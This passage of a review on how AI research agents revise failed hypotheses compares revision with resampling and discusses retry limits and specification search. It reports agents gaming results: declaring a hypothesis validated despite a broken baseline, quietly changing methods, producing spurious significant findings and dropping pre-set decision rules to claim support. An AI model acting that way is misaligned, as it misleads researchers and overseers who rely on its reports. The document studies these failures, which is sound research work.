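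### Missing records of failure

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, suggest that agents revise poorly because their models are trained on scientific papers, which mostly report what worked. These papers rarely describe abandoned ideas, so a model sees few examples of someone deciding to give up a hypothesis. Two of the paper's senior authors also led the study of agent traces, so the two papers are not independent.

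Bisht and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Ding and Li in which LLMs in simulated research settings could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. They also cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose reaction conditions better than experienced chemists. The chemistry result shows that failures contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence about revision because the model predicted which reactions would work and did not have to change its own hypotheses.

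If the explanation is right, more rounds of the same loop won't teach a model when to stop defending an idea. Bisht and colleagues propose training models on scientific simulations that can check the models' answers, and giving agents a lasting record of their beliefs, which they can revise during an investigation.

### Four attempts to write a paper

Trehan and Chopra describe what agents did after failures in four longer research projects. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs.

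| Idea | What went wrong | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teach game-playing agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners | software errors and a complex program | blamed the wrong software and wrote a simplified prototype |
| Combine a model of an uncertain environment with a search over possible plans | training was too slow and timed out | replaced the planned search with a simpler method |
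| Train a model of an environment to reproduce what a vision model perceives | the comparison system scored 95% below its published level | declared the hypothesis validated |
| Detect harmful prompts from inconsistent answers | the detector performed badly | proposed and tested reasons for its failure |

In the second project, the coding agent treated a slow program as an error and fixed it by changing the method, so its results could provide little evidence about the original hypothesis. The test was also too easy, because both the new system and the baseline had a failure rate of zero.

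The third project is a clear case of Duhem's problem. The program had been passing zeros to the comparison system instead of real rewards, so the system had nothing to learn from. Reproducing a published result before testing a new idea helps catch such errors. If the known method doesn't work, the researchers should suspect the program before concluding anything about the hypothesis.

A separate evaluation agent detected the changed method in the second project and the invalid comparison in the third. At other times the evaluators missed obvious failures because they read the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra recommend checking the logs and the original data.

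Only the fourth project led to a finished paper. The original idea was that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) would cause an internal conflict and make the model's answers vary. The detector based on this idea worked badly, so the Revision Agent changed the project to investigate why. The new explanation was that well-trained models refuse harmful requests in almost the same words each time, which makes their answers look consistent.

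This revision made new predictions, including that more than 80% of the prompts the detector missed would show this pattern of near-identical answers. The final paper reported 73–97%, so the explanation held up reasonably well, although the low end of the range fell short of the prediction.

It is still only one success in four, and people had to help by pointing out meaningless outputs that the evaluator had missed. They also ended most failed experiments themselves instead of sending them to the Revision Agent, so the project provides little evidence of how often that agent would have found a productive revision.

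### Fixing the experiments but not the idea

In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied revision on a larger scale, using 30 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, 25 of them rejected and five borderline accepted. An agent received each paper with its code and reviews, ran new experiments and revised the manuscript. An LLM reviewer then criticized the new version without seeing the old ones, and the cycle continued for five rounds.

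The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85.3%), such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing. It resolved only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea's novelty or significance (11.1%).

The second figure is low partly because the agent had instructions to keep the paper's central contribution and to record an objection as unresolved if answering it would require a different contribution. These 18 cases show that a loop can fix nearly everything around an idea without changing the idea. They don't show what the system would do with a refuted hypothesis, because a paper can be unoriginal without being false.

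The reviewer's remaining objections to the ideas were mostly well founded. Of the 17 objections that remained after all the rounds, 14 cited specific earlier work. The researchers found all 23 cited papers and judged that they supported the objections.

Better execution can also correct a scientific claim. A paper on attacks that plant a hidden trigger in an image-processing model originally attributed the whole loss of image quality to the attack. The revised paper also tested the trigger on a clean model and found that covering part of the image was a confounder that caused some of the loss. In one comparison, image quality fell by 76.4%, of which 30.4 percentage points came from the covering and 46.0 from the attack.

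The overall scores are less conclusive. The loop's own reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each an average of 6.53. A second reviewer that had not guided the revisions gave averages of 5.50 and 6.15, a little over half the gain. Taking the best of five versions also inflates both gains, since scores vary from round to round. One paper, for example, started at 7 and then received 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7.

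Vats and colleagues also ran a version that gave the agent the same general instruction each round, to criticize its own work. This version improved much less than the one with fresh reviews. But only the loop's own reviewer scored the two versions, which favours papers revised to satisfy that reviewer.

### Small edits to a damaged pathway

Another approach limits what a revision can change. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) took 20 biological pathways (chains of biochemical reactions) from the public database Reactome and planted errors amounting to 10–40% of the steps. In one corrupted step, an enzyme attaches a peptide that it actually cuts off.

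An LLM controller examined the pathway statement by statement and chose one small action at a time. It could remove a part, look for evidence and add something, or have agents debate a disputed claim. The researchers compared this method with asking the LLM directly for a corrected pathway, asking it to reason step by step, and using a ReAct agent.

The small-move system removed the largest share of the planted errors. It also preserved more of the correct content than ReAct, which tended to rewrite large parts of a pathway at once. An LLM judge decided whether each error remained, and its verdicts closely matched those of two biologists on a sample of 20.

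These are better conclusions, since the repaired pathways were closer to the published ones. But the task favoured small edits because most of each pathway was already correct. The pathways were also public, so the LLM could have learned them in training. The system had to find the errors by reading the text, without a failed experimental result to guide it. The experiment therefore shows that local editing can repair a hypothesis, but it does not show that the system can learn from a failed test.

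The advantage mostly disappeared on a harder task, reconstructing 100 pathways from brief descriptions. ReAct scored slightly higher on the main accuracy measure, though the difference was not statistically significant. Dobrowolska and colleagues found that their system recovered more of the detailed reactions, but the LLM judge's assessments matched the biologists' less closely on this task.

### Keeping a record of beliefs

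Takahara and Mizoguchi's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, 2026) requires the agent to record each hypothesis in a permanent log, with a starting probability and a reason for it. As the agent runs tests, it adds evidence to the entry, and it can change the probability only when it does so. If the evidence is a calculation, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. It can mark a hypothesis as supported at a probability of 0.8 or above and as refuted at 0.2 or below. It shelves hypotheses it can't test further.

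In tests of the protocol, an agent using GPT-5.5 worked on three questions about crystals. For each family of compounds, it had to find out which crystal structure a machine-learned model of atomic forces favoured, and explain the pattern. In one run, the agent gave an electronic explanation a probability of 0.50 and lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. The agent then turned to a different explanation, part of which survived in its final rule. This sequence would have been hard to reconstruct from an ordinary log.

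The researchers compared the protocol with a planning agent that used the same model and computational tools, running each three times. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates, while the agent with the protocol regularly moved from evidence to a new belief and then to a verdict. The study's design partly explains this difference, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs, and each use that changed a belief counted as an update. The planning agent may have revised its beliefs without recording a probability.

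Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right to trust these hypotheses or may not have tested them severely enough.

Merged hypotheses are especially suspect. They started at 0.81 on average, above the threshold for support, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones. Evidence for a merged hypothesis's parents can justify some confidence in it. But if it includes all of its parents' claims, it can't be more probable than the least probable parent. Merging could therefore make the agent more confident in a hypothesis that has more ways to be wrong.

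The agent did check each final rule by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, which is better evidence than the rule's fit to the results that produced it. But the agent judged its own evidence, and Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of its conclusions with the planning agent's. Their results show that the protocol makes revisions easier to inspect but leave open whether it makes the final hypotheses more accurate.

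Researchers could measure accuracy by giving both agents problems whose answers the researchers know but the agents don't, and counting how often each agent is right. EpiCompass did better than a plain loop in tests of this kind, but its record of evidence was only one of several differences between the two.

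## Revision compared with starting again

An agent that revises its answer and gets it right on the fifth attempt may have learned from its failures, or it may have succeeded just because it had more chances. To find out which, researchers compare revision with resampling (fresh attempts at the original question). Most of these comparisons use mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers.

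### A model with two rates

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use two rates to describe what happens when an LLM keeps revising its answers:

- a is the chance that a right answer stays right after a revision.
- b is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

If a share P of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

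aP + b(1 − P)

Accuracy stops changing when revisions spoil as many right answers as they fix wrong ones, so that (1 − a)P = b(1 − P). Solving for P gives the level at which accuracy settles:

b / (1 − a + b)

Suppose a is 0.95 and b is 0.10. Accuracy then settles at 0.10/0.15, or 66.7%, wherever it starts:

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5% | 78.0% |
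| 5 | 59.3% | 72.6% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 69.3% |

Each round multiplies the remaining gap by a − b, which is 0.85 here.

If a round of revision leaves 95% of right answers alone and fixes 10% of wrong ones, then in a set of 100 answers with 80 right, it will on average spoil 4 and fix 2. The same process can improve a set that starts with more wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round for eight LLMs, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, with results close to those measured. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct, and accuracy approached the same level each time.

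The calculation assumes that the LLM receives only its latest answer and that the rates a and b stay the same across rounds, so it may not hold for an agent that reads a full log of its attempts. Yang and colleagues also tested it only without outside feedback. A scientific loop gets a new test result each round, which could change both rates.

### Blind retrying and perfect checks

For a single question, a fresh attempt has the same chance p of being right whatever the previous answer was. For blind retrying, therefore, a = b = p and the formula gives a final accuracy of p, so the last of ten blind attempts is no more likely to be right than the first.

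Across many questions, however, a can exceed b even if the LLM never sees its earlier answers. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine-tenths of the right answers are then to easy questions, so a is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. By the same reasoning, b is 0.18. Accuracy stays at 50%. A high a and a low b therefore don't prove that an LLM can recognize its right answers, because they may only reflect differences in difficulty.

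A perfect check makes retrying much more useful. If the loop replaces an answer only when it is wrong, a equals 1, and accuracy approaches 100% as long as b stays above zero. With b at 0.10 and a start of 50%, accuracy reaches 70.5% after five rounds and 82.6% after ten. This works for blind retrying as well as for revision, so a good test can make a loop look as though it is learning when it isn't. (Real tests also pass some wrong answers, which limits the gain.)

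### Giving both methods the same budget

In Self-Refine (2023), an LLM answers a question, criticizes its answer and rewrites it. Three rounds take seven calls. Comparing the final answer with one from a single call would not separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of six extra calls. A fair control uses the same amount of compute for fresh attempts, then chooses among them with a test or by taking the most common answer.

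In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked LLMs to correct their answers without telling them whether the answers were right, and the corrections often made the answers worse. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) says they also found that many reported gains came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop, which amounts to setting a to 1. Olausson and colleagues studied program repair the same year. According to *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), they concluded that repair is often no better than drawing more independent samples. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how far repeated sampling alone can raise accuracy.

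Researchers can match budgets by number of attempts, amount of text, price or time, and the choice can affect the result. For example, a critique adds text without being a new attempt, and fresh attempts can run in parallel while each revision has to wait for the one before it.

### Seven methods against a majority vote

Mirzaei compared seven prompting methods with majority voting and counted every token (a word or part of a word) that the LLM generated. The LLM first wrote 16 independent solutions to each question. Mirzaei then repeatedly drew smaller groups from the 16 and took a vote in each group to work out how accurate voting would be for any given number of tokens. The test for each method was whether it was more accurate than voting with the same number of tokens.

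The tests used three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. Mirzaei ran only four of the methods on the largest version, so there were 36 comparisons in all. No method was reliably better than voting in any of them. In ten, a method was reliably worse, although only two of these results remained significant after a stricter statistical correction for all 36.

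The table shows the results for Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion, two methods that rewrite answers. In Reflexion, the LLM reflects on its mistakes and tries again. Mirzaei forced this version to retry three times on every question.

| Parameters and benchmark | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote at Self-Refine's cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at forced Reflexion's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
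| 1.5 billion, GSM8K (school problems) | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 (competition problems) | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

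In five of the six rows, Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single attempt, although it generated about five or six times as much text. In those rows, voting with as much text as Self-Refine was 3.6 to 6.3 points more accurate.

Another method asked the LLM to pick the best of eight solutions. Mirzaei compared its choice with a vote on the same eight solutions, so only the final step differed. Voting scored 5.3 to 17.3 points higher for the two smaller versions of the LLM, but only 1.3 to 2.0 points higher for the largest, which could be chance. The gap shrank mainly because the largest version usually agreed with the vote. When they disagreed and one of them was right, the LLM was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500.

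The original Reflexion method retries only if the LLM judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest version of Qwen2.5 judged all 300 of its answers to be correct, although 26% of those on the school problems were wrong. Its accuracy looked good for the compute it used because it made only one attempt at each problem. Final accuracy alone wouldn't show this, so Mirzaei recommends also reporting how often the loop retries.

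These LLMs are far smaller than those in most research agents. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response also cut off some answers. When Mirzaei kept only the questions that every method finished, Self-Refine's disadvantage on MATH-500 with the largest version shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Mathematics also suits majority voting, which needs answers that match exactly. Majority voting can't choose among ten hypotheses that all make different claims. Mirzaei accepts that revision may work better on open-ended tasks, where the alternative might be to pick a fresh attempt at random.

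### A placebo for program repair

Verma's experiment separates the effect of seeing a failed attempt from the effect of learning why it failed. Three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote programs for 378 short tasks. When a program failed its tests, the LLM got up to eight retries under one of four conditions. The table gives the share of tasks solved by the end, with the result of a single attempt for comparison:

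| Condition | What the retry prompt added to the task | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | no retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | the failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
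| Reflection | the same as feedback, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Feedback raised the smallest version's success rate by 12.2 points over a single attempt, but left it 6.1 points below the rate from resampling. The test output listed the failing input with the expected and actual results, yet it made no detectable difference compared with the placebo at any size.

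Each run ended as soon as a program passed, so a retry could never spoil a right answer. This means a was 1 and the conditions differed only in b, the chance of fixing a wrong program. For the two smaller versions of the LLM, b was lower when the LLM's input included its earlier output. For the largest, the four conditions gave similar results. Reflection scored 0.8 points higher than resampling, which could be due to chance, and used 2.5 times as much text.

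### Anchoring to the failed attempt

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency of an LLM to stay close to an attempt it has seen. To measure it, Verma scored each program's similarity to the previous one from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.95 as nearly identical. When the LLM saw its failed program, 33–68% of its retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2–14% under resampling.

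A longer prompt might also have distracted the LLMs, but two experiments count against this explanation. Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, added up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy was 62.2% without the code and 63.2% with 32,000 tokens of it.

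Gu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also had an LLM write up to eight fresh solutions to each problem, and compared these with equally long chains in which it revised its earlier solutions. Fresh solutions did better in both competition mathematics and programming. Some of this advantage could have come from choosing among several candidates, so the researchers chose among the revisions in the same way. This narrowed the gap in programming but did not close it.

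The revisions were also more alike than the fresh solutions. In one chain, Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth solutions to a counting problem both gave 147 instead of the correct 735, with almost the same argument. Attention patterns inside the LLM linked new text to matching passages in earlier solutions, whether those solutions were right or wrong.

The LLMs also generated less reasoning when they could see earlier solutions, especially when they could see all of them. Revision therefore produced as many solutions as starting again but less text, which may explain part of the gap. On mathematics, showing only the latest solution worked slightly better than showing all of them.

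Anchoring does less damage to better LLMs. Verma repeated the experiment with a second family of LLMs and with one Qwen version at full numerical precision, for six configurations in all. The weakest LLM solved 20% of tasks at its first attempt and, with the placebo, finished 13.8 points behind resampling. The strongest solved 71% at its first attempt and finished only 1.9 points behind. The correlation between first-attempt success and the size of the penalty had a magnitude of 0.96. Verma argues that staying close to a failed attempt does less harm when the attempt was nearly right.

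Part of this trend arises because a better LLM has fewer failed tasks to retry. As a share of the tasks that needed a retry, the penalty was about 17% for the weakest LLM and 7% for the strongest. But it was also about 17% for an LLM that solved 60% of tasks at first, so the penalty falls less steadily than the correlation suggests.

### The case for revising

Revision should have an advantage over starting again when the failure is informative. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving LLMs the error messages from a programming benchmark's hidden tests as well as its public ones, so that every wrong program came with some explanation of its failure. Revision then caught up with fresh attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for an LLM with 14 billion parameters, but not for one with 7 billion. The hidden tests also decided the final score and wouldn't be available to a loop in ordinary use, so the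 result shows how well revision can do with complete feedback.

Laboratory results can be more informative than an error message. For example, the A-Lab's earlier failures to make CaFe₂P₂O₉ revealed a dead end, which its successful recipe avoided. If the lab had started again without those results, it would have had no basis for avoiding that dead end.

Resampling also has a weakness, because later samples tend to repeat earlier ones. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, grouped solutions to a set of competition problems by the similarity of their reasoning. On average, two solutions to a problem fell into about 1.2 groups, and 32 solutions into only about 2.5.

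Their alternative is to write eight solutions, put each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then take a vote. On MATH-500, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to 58.0%, from 29.4% with a plain vote. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter LLM specialized in mathematics rose from 79.0% to 81.6%.

But the full method calls the LLM 104 times per question, compared with 8 for the plain vote, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give voting the same amount of computation. The criticism itself seems to have contributed little, since the smaller LLM still reached 55.6% accuracy without it. The 29.4% starting point also looks low. In Mirzaei's tests, an instruction-tuned LLM of the same family and size reached 58.0% on part of the same benchmark with a plain vote among eight solutions.

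Developers can also train LLMs to revise better, and Bilal and colleagues describe two methods for doing so. SCoRe, from 2024, uses reinforcement learning over several turns to strengthen self-correction. ReVISE, from 2025, trains an LLM to check its own answer and decide whether to stop or refine it. Such training could raise a by teaching the LLM to leave right answers alone, and raise b by teaching it to make larger changes to wrong ones.

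Some evidence suggests that training can improve an LLM's judgement of its own solutions. Mirzaei cites a study in which an LLM with about 7 billion parameters beat majority voting after being trained to check solutions. Mirzaei's LLM of that size, which lacked this training, only matched majority voting.

A test of trained revision also needs a fair control. *iGRPO* (2026) trains an LLM to improve on the best of its own drafts, and gives every training method it compares eight completions per question. This separates the effect of seeing a draft from the effect of extra samples during training. To show that revision is worth the compute it uses after training, researchers would also have to give each method equal compute when the trained LLM answers new questions.

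### Tests on frontier models from 2026

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared revision with resampling on much larger LLMs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. In the revision condition, the agent read a summary of its previous attempt before trying again. Another condition combined the two approaches. After each attempt, the LLM updated the agent's scaffold, including its instructions and tools, and the agent then started the task afresh.

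The researchers ran every condition with and without access to the tests that scored the tasks. Without the tests, the LLM itself chose the best of its five fresh attempts, and in the other two conditions its last attempt was used. With the tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed, and in the two conditions that used earlier attempts, the LLM was also told whether its previous attempt had passed.

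| LLM | Fresh attempts | Revision | Fresh attempts with an updated scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Without tests** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 73.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.9% | 61.8% | 61.2% |
| Average | 72.3% | 69.3% | 71.8% |
| **With tests** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
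| Average | 82.0% | 87.1% | 85.6% |

Without the tests, all three LLMs scored higher with fresh attempts than with revision, and the order reversed for all three when they had the tests. Some of the gaps are small (one task is worth about 1.1 points), but the order was the same for Claude Opus 4.6 with ten attempts.

The two-rate model helps explain the reversal. Without tests, a revision can replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-5.4 solved 75.3% of the tasks with one attempt and only 73.0% after four rounds of revision. With tests, the loop keeps any attempt that passes, so further revision can't lose it.

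That doesn't explain why revision also beat fresh attempts, which had the same protection. These LLMs must have got something useful from their failed attempts, although the only feedback from the tests was that they had failed. Verma's small LLMs got equally limited feedback from the placebo, but no such benefit. Apart from the size of the LLMs, one difference is that the summary covered a whole series of commands and their results, which contains more information than a short program.

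The comparison gave revision and starting again the same number of attempts but did not match their token use, and revision needed extra text for the summaries. There seems to be no equal-token comparison on a 2026 frontier model. Newer LLMs also outperform these three and may make better use of their failures.

### When to revise, restart or stop

After a failed attempt, a loop can build on that attempt or try something new. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploitation and exploration, and the best plan often mixes the two.

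Suppose a fresh attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success. The first revision of a failed attempt has a 30% chance, because the failure reveals something, but the chance halves with each further revision of the same attempt. A reliable test ends the run at the first success. With four attempts in total, the chances are:

| Plan | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Four fresh attempts | 59.0% |
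| One fresh attempt, then three revisions of it | 56.0% |
| One fresh attempt and one revision, then the same again | 68.6% |

The loop should keep revising while a revision is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, and then restart. If one takes more resources than the other, the loop should compare their chances of success per unit of resources used.

*WybeCoder* (2026) reports when GPT-5 does better by starting again than by continuing to revise as it writes formally verified programs. For a simple agent that revised its work step by step, splitting the budget between separate attempts became better at 22 LLM calls. A system that divided each problem into smaller goals kept improving within a single attempt up to about 1,200 calls. The right time to restart therefore depends heavily on how the loop is built, and developers have to measure it for their own system.

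Verma found that about half of the total gain from eight retries came in the first two, and advises developers of small coding agents to stop at about two. But returns can decline even when an LLM can still produce new ideas. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, if a perfect check keeps every right answer, the first blind retry fixes 18% of the wrong answers and the second fixes only 11%, because few of the easy questions are left.

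Anchoring is a more direct reason to restart. If a revision is nearly identical to the previous attempt, or fails in exactly the same way, another revision is unlikely to help. A loop can check for this automatically by comparing the two texts.

A restart can keep what the loop has learned. In one task from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to recover data from a damaged database, but it opened the database before making a copy, which destroyed a file it needed. The updated instructions told it to make a copy first, and the next attempt succeeded. A scientific loop could also pass on its experimental results while leaving out the failed hypothesis. Fresh attempts with an updated scaffold came second on average both with and without tests, so this approach may be sensible when developers don't know how good their feedback is.

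When to stop depends on the evaluator. Without a reliable test, each revision may turn a right answer into a wrong one. At the rates in the first example (a = 0.95 and b = 0.10), another revision lowers the chance of a right answer once that chance exceeds two-thirds. Developers can estimate both rates by running one round of revision on problems with known answers. With a reliable test, the loop can stop as soon as an answer passes, or earlier if success becomes too unlikely to justify another test. Stopping early makes sense much sooner when each test takes a day in a laboratory than when it takes a second on a computer.

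## Retrying until a test is passed

Because most tests pass some false hypotheses, each retry gives the loop another chance to accept one.

### Twenty tries at one test

Suppose that 1% of the hypotheses a loop proposes are true. The test passes 80% of true hypotheses (its power) and 5% of false ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are true and 80 of these pass. The other 9,900 are false and 495 of them pass. Only 80 of the 575 passing hypotheses, or 14%, are true.

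Now suppose the loop stops at the first pass or after 20 independent tries. Each try has a 5.75% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9425²⁰, or 69%. The hypothesis that passes is still true only 14% of the time. The pass is also poor evidence that the loop works, because a loop that proposed only false hypotheses would get a pass within 20 tries 64% of the time.

If revision raises the share of true proposals to 30%, then out of 10,000 proposals, 2,400 true ones and 350 false ones pass. About 87% of the proposals that pass are therefore true.

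*The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) expresses this relationship in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the test's power divided by its false-positive rate, which here is 0.80/0.05 = 16. Odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99, and odds of 3 to 7 become 48 to 7. Collecting more data can raise the power to at most 100%. With that power and the same 5% false-positive rate, a hypothesis that passes would be true 16.8% of the time if 1% of proposals are true, and 89.6% of the time if 30% are.

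Revision can also lead the loop to produce hypotheses that pass whether or not they are true. If revision raises the pass rate of false hypotheses from 5% to 20%, the multiplier falls from 16 to 4. A hypothesis that passes is then true 63% of the time when 30% of proposals are true, and 4% of the time when 1% are. Both kinds of change make passes more frequent, so a rising pass rate doesn't show which one has happened.

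### The ceiling on retrying

The chance that a run ends with a true hypothesis is the chance that anything passes, multiplied by the share of passes that are true. With 1% of proposals true, the results are:

| Tries allowed | Ends with a true hypothesis | Ends with a false one | Nothing passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| 20 | 10% | 60% | 31% |
| 100 | 14% | 86% | under 1% |

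Allowing more tries makes a pass almost certain, but only 14% of the hypotheses that pass are true, so accuracy can't exceed 14%. A proof checker avoids this limit because it rejects every invalid proof.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on what retrying can achieve for LLMs that write programs. They had each LLM write at least 200 solutions to every task in the HumanEval benchmark and used the benchmark's own tests as the evaluator. They then ran a larger set of hidden tests to find wrong programs that had passed. Weaker LLMs had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the benchmark's tests. For some, this share was so high that even unlimited retrying could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

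The table assumes that every question is equally hard. In practice, later passes tend to be less trustworthy because the easier questions drop out quickly. Suppose that 30% of proposals are true on half of the questions and only 1% are true on the other half. Then 75% of passes on the first try are right, compared with 37% of new passes on the tenth try and 16% on the twentieth.

A false pass may also do harm, for instance by putting a faulty program into use. With 1% of proposals true, each try has a 0.8% chance of producing a true pass and a 4.95% chance of producing a false one. Further tries are therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a false pass is less than about 0.16 times the benefit of a true one, even if the tries use no resources. With 30% of proposals true, the limit is about 6.9 times the benefit. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below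 10, and could be zero for weak LLMs when a wrong program did more harm than a right one did good.

The LLMs in that study are now old, but the ceiling is a mathematical result that applies to any blind retrying with an imperfect test. A stricter test or better proposals can raise it.

### Many analyses of one data set

An analyst can also test the same hypothesis repeatedly, changing the analysis until a result is significant. This is called a specification search. To show that more water raises yield, the greenhouse loop could count the fruit or weigh it, leave out unusual plants, use only the July data, or adjust for shade in several ways.

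Retrying the same hypothesis does more damage than testing a fresh one each time, because one false hypothesis gets all the chances to pass. If the loop tries 20 independent analyses, a false hypothesis passes at least one of them 64% of the time, and a true one almost always does. The multiplier falls from 16 to about 1.6, so when 1% of hypotheses are true, fewer than 2% of those that pass are true. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which makes the real effect smaller. Pollanen shows that with an unlimited search the multiplier can fall to 1, which means a significant result provides no evidence.

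Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested how often AI agents produce such results. One simulated trial of an employment programme had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any outcome. Four frontier agents, asked for a compelling finding from simulated data with no real effects, reported a significant one between 54% and 98% of the time. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol. A single test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time.

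The request invited the agents to explore, so these rates don't show what happens when a researcher specifies the analysis. Agents also differ in how much their choice of analysis depends on the results. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose a given analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same one. On a different data set, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose a given analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

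### Agents told to find a favoured result

A search can change the estimates or only the conclusion the agent draws from them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, distinguished these two effects. They gave agents the data from an earlier project in which 73 human teams had tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5) each did the task 20 times with an ordinary prompt and 20 times with one that told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

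| | Claude Code, ordinary prompt | Claude Code, told to select | Codex, ordinary prompt | Codex, told to select |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The changes in the estimates were small enough to be due to chance, but Claude Code reversed its verdicts, mostly by leaving out the rule for reaching one, such as declaring support only if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. Under the ordinary prompt, 10 of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, but only 2 did when it was told to select results. In that condition, 12 plans had no explicit rule, and at least 10 of them led to a verdict of support. Only three runs loosened a rule instead of omitting it.

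Claude Code could reach these verdicts without new estimates, because about a fifth of the roughly 53 estimates it produced per run with the ordinary prompt already favoured the hypothesis. A reader who checked only the full set of estimates, or only the conclusion, would have missed the change.

Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents that they were social scientists who believed the hypothesis. This had no detectable effect on the average estimates, and the number of supportive verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. The large effect came from one agent on one question, after the researchers explicitly told it to be selective.

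### Selective reporting without an instruction

Research agents can also report selectively because of their design. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write papers about them. In each, an LLM scores or compares the finished experiments, and the system develops the preferred one further or uses it in the paper.

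The researchers took 20 projects from each system and found five experiments in each project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. If the system ignored test scores, its choices should have stayed the same. Over 200 trials per condition, they changed considerably:

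| | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
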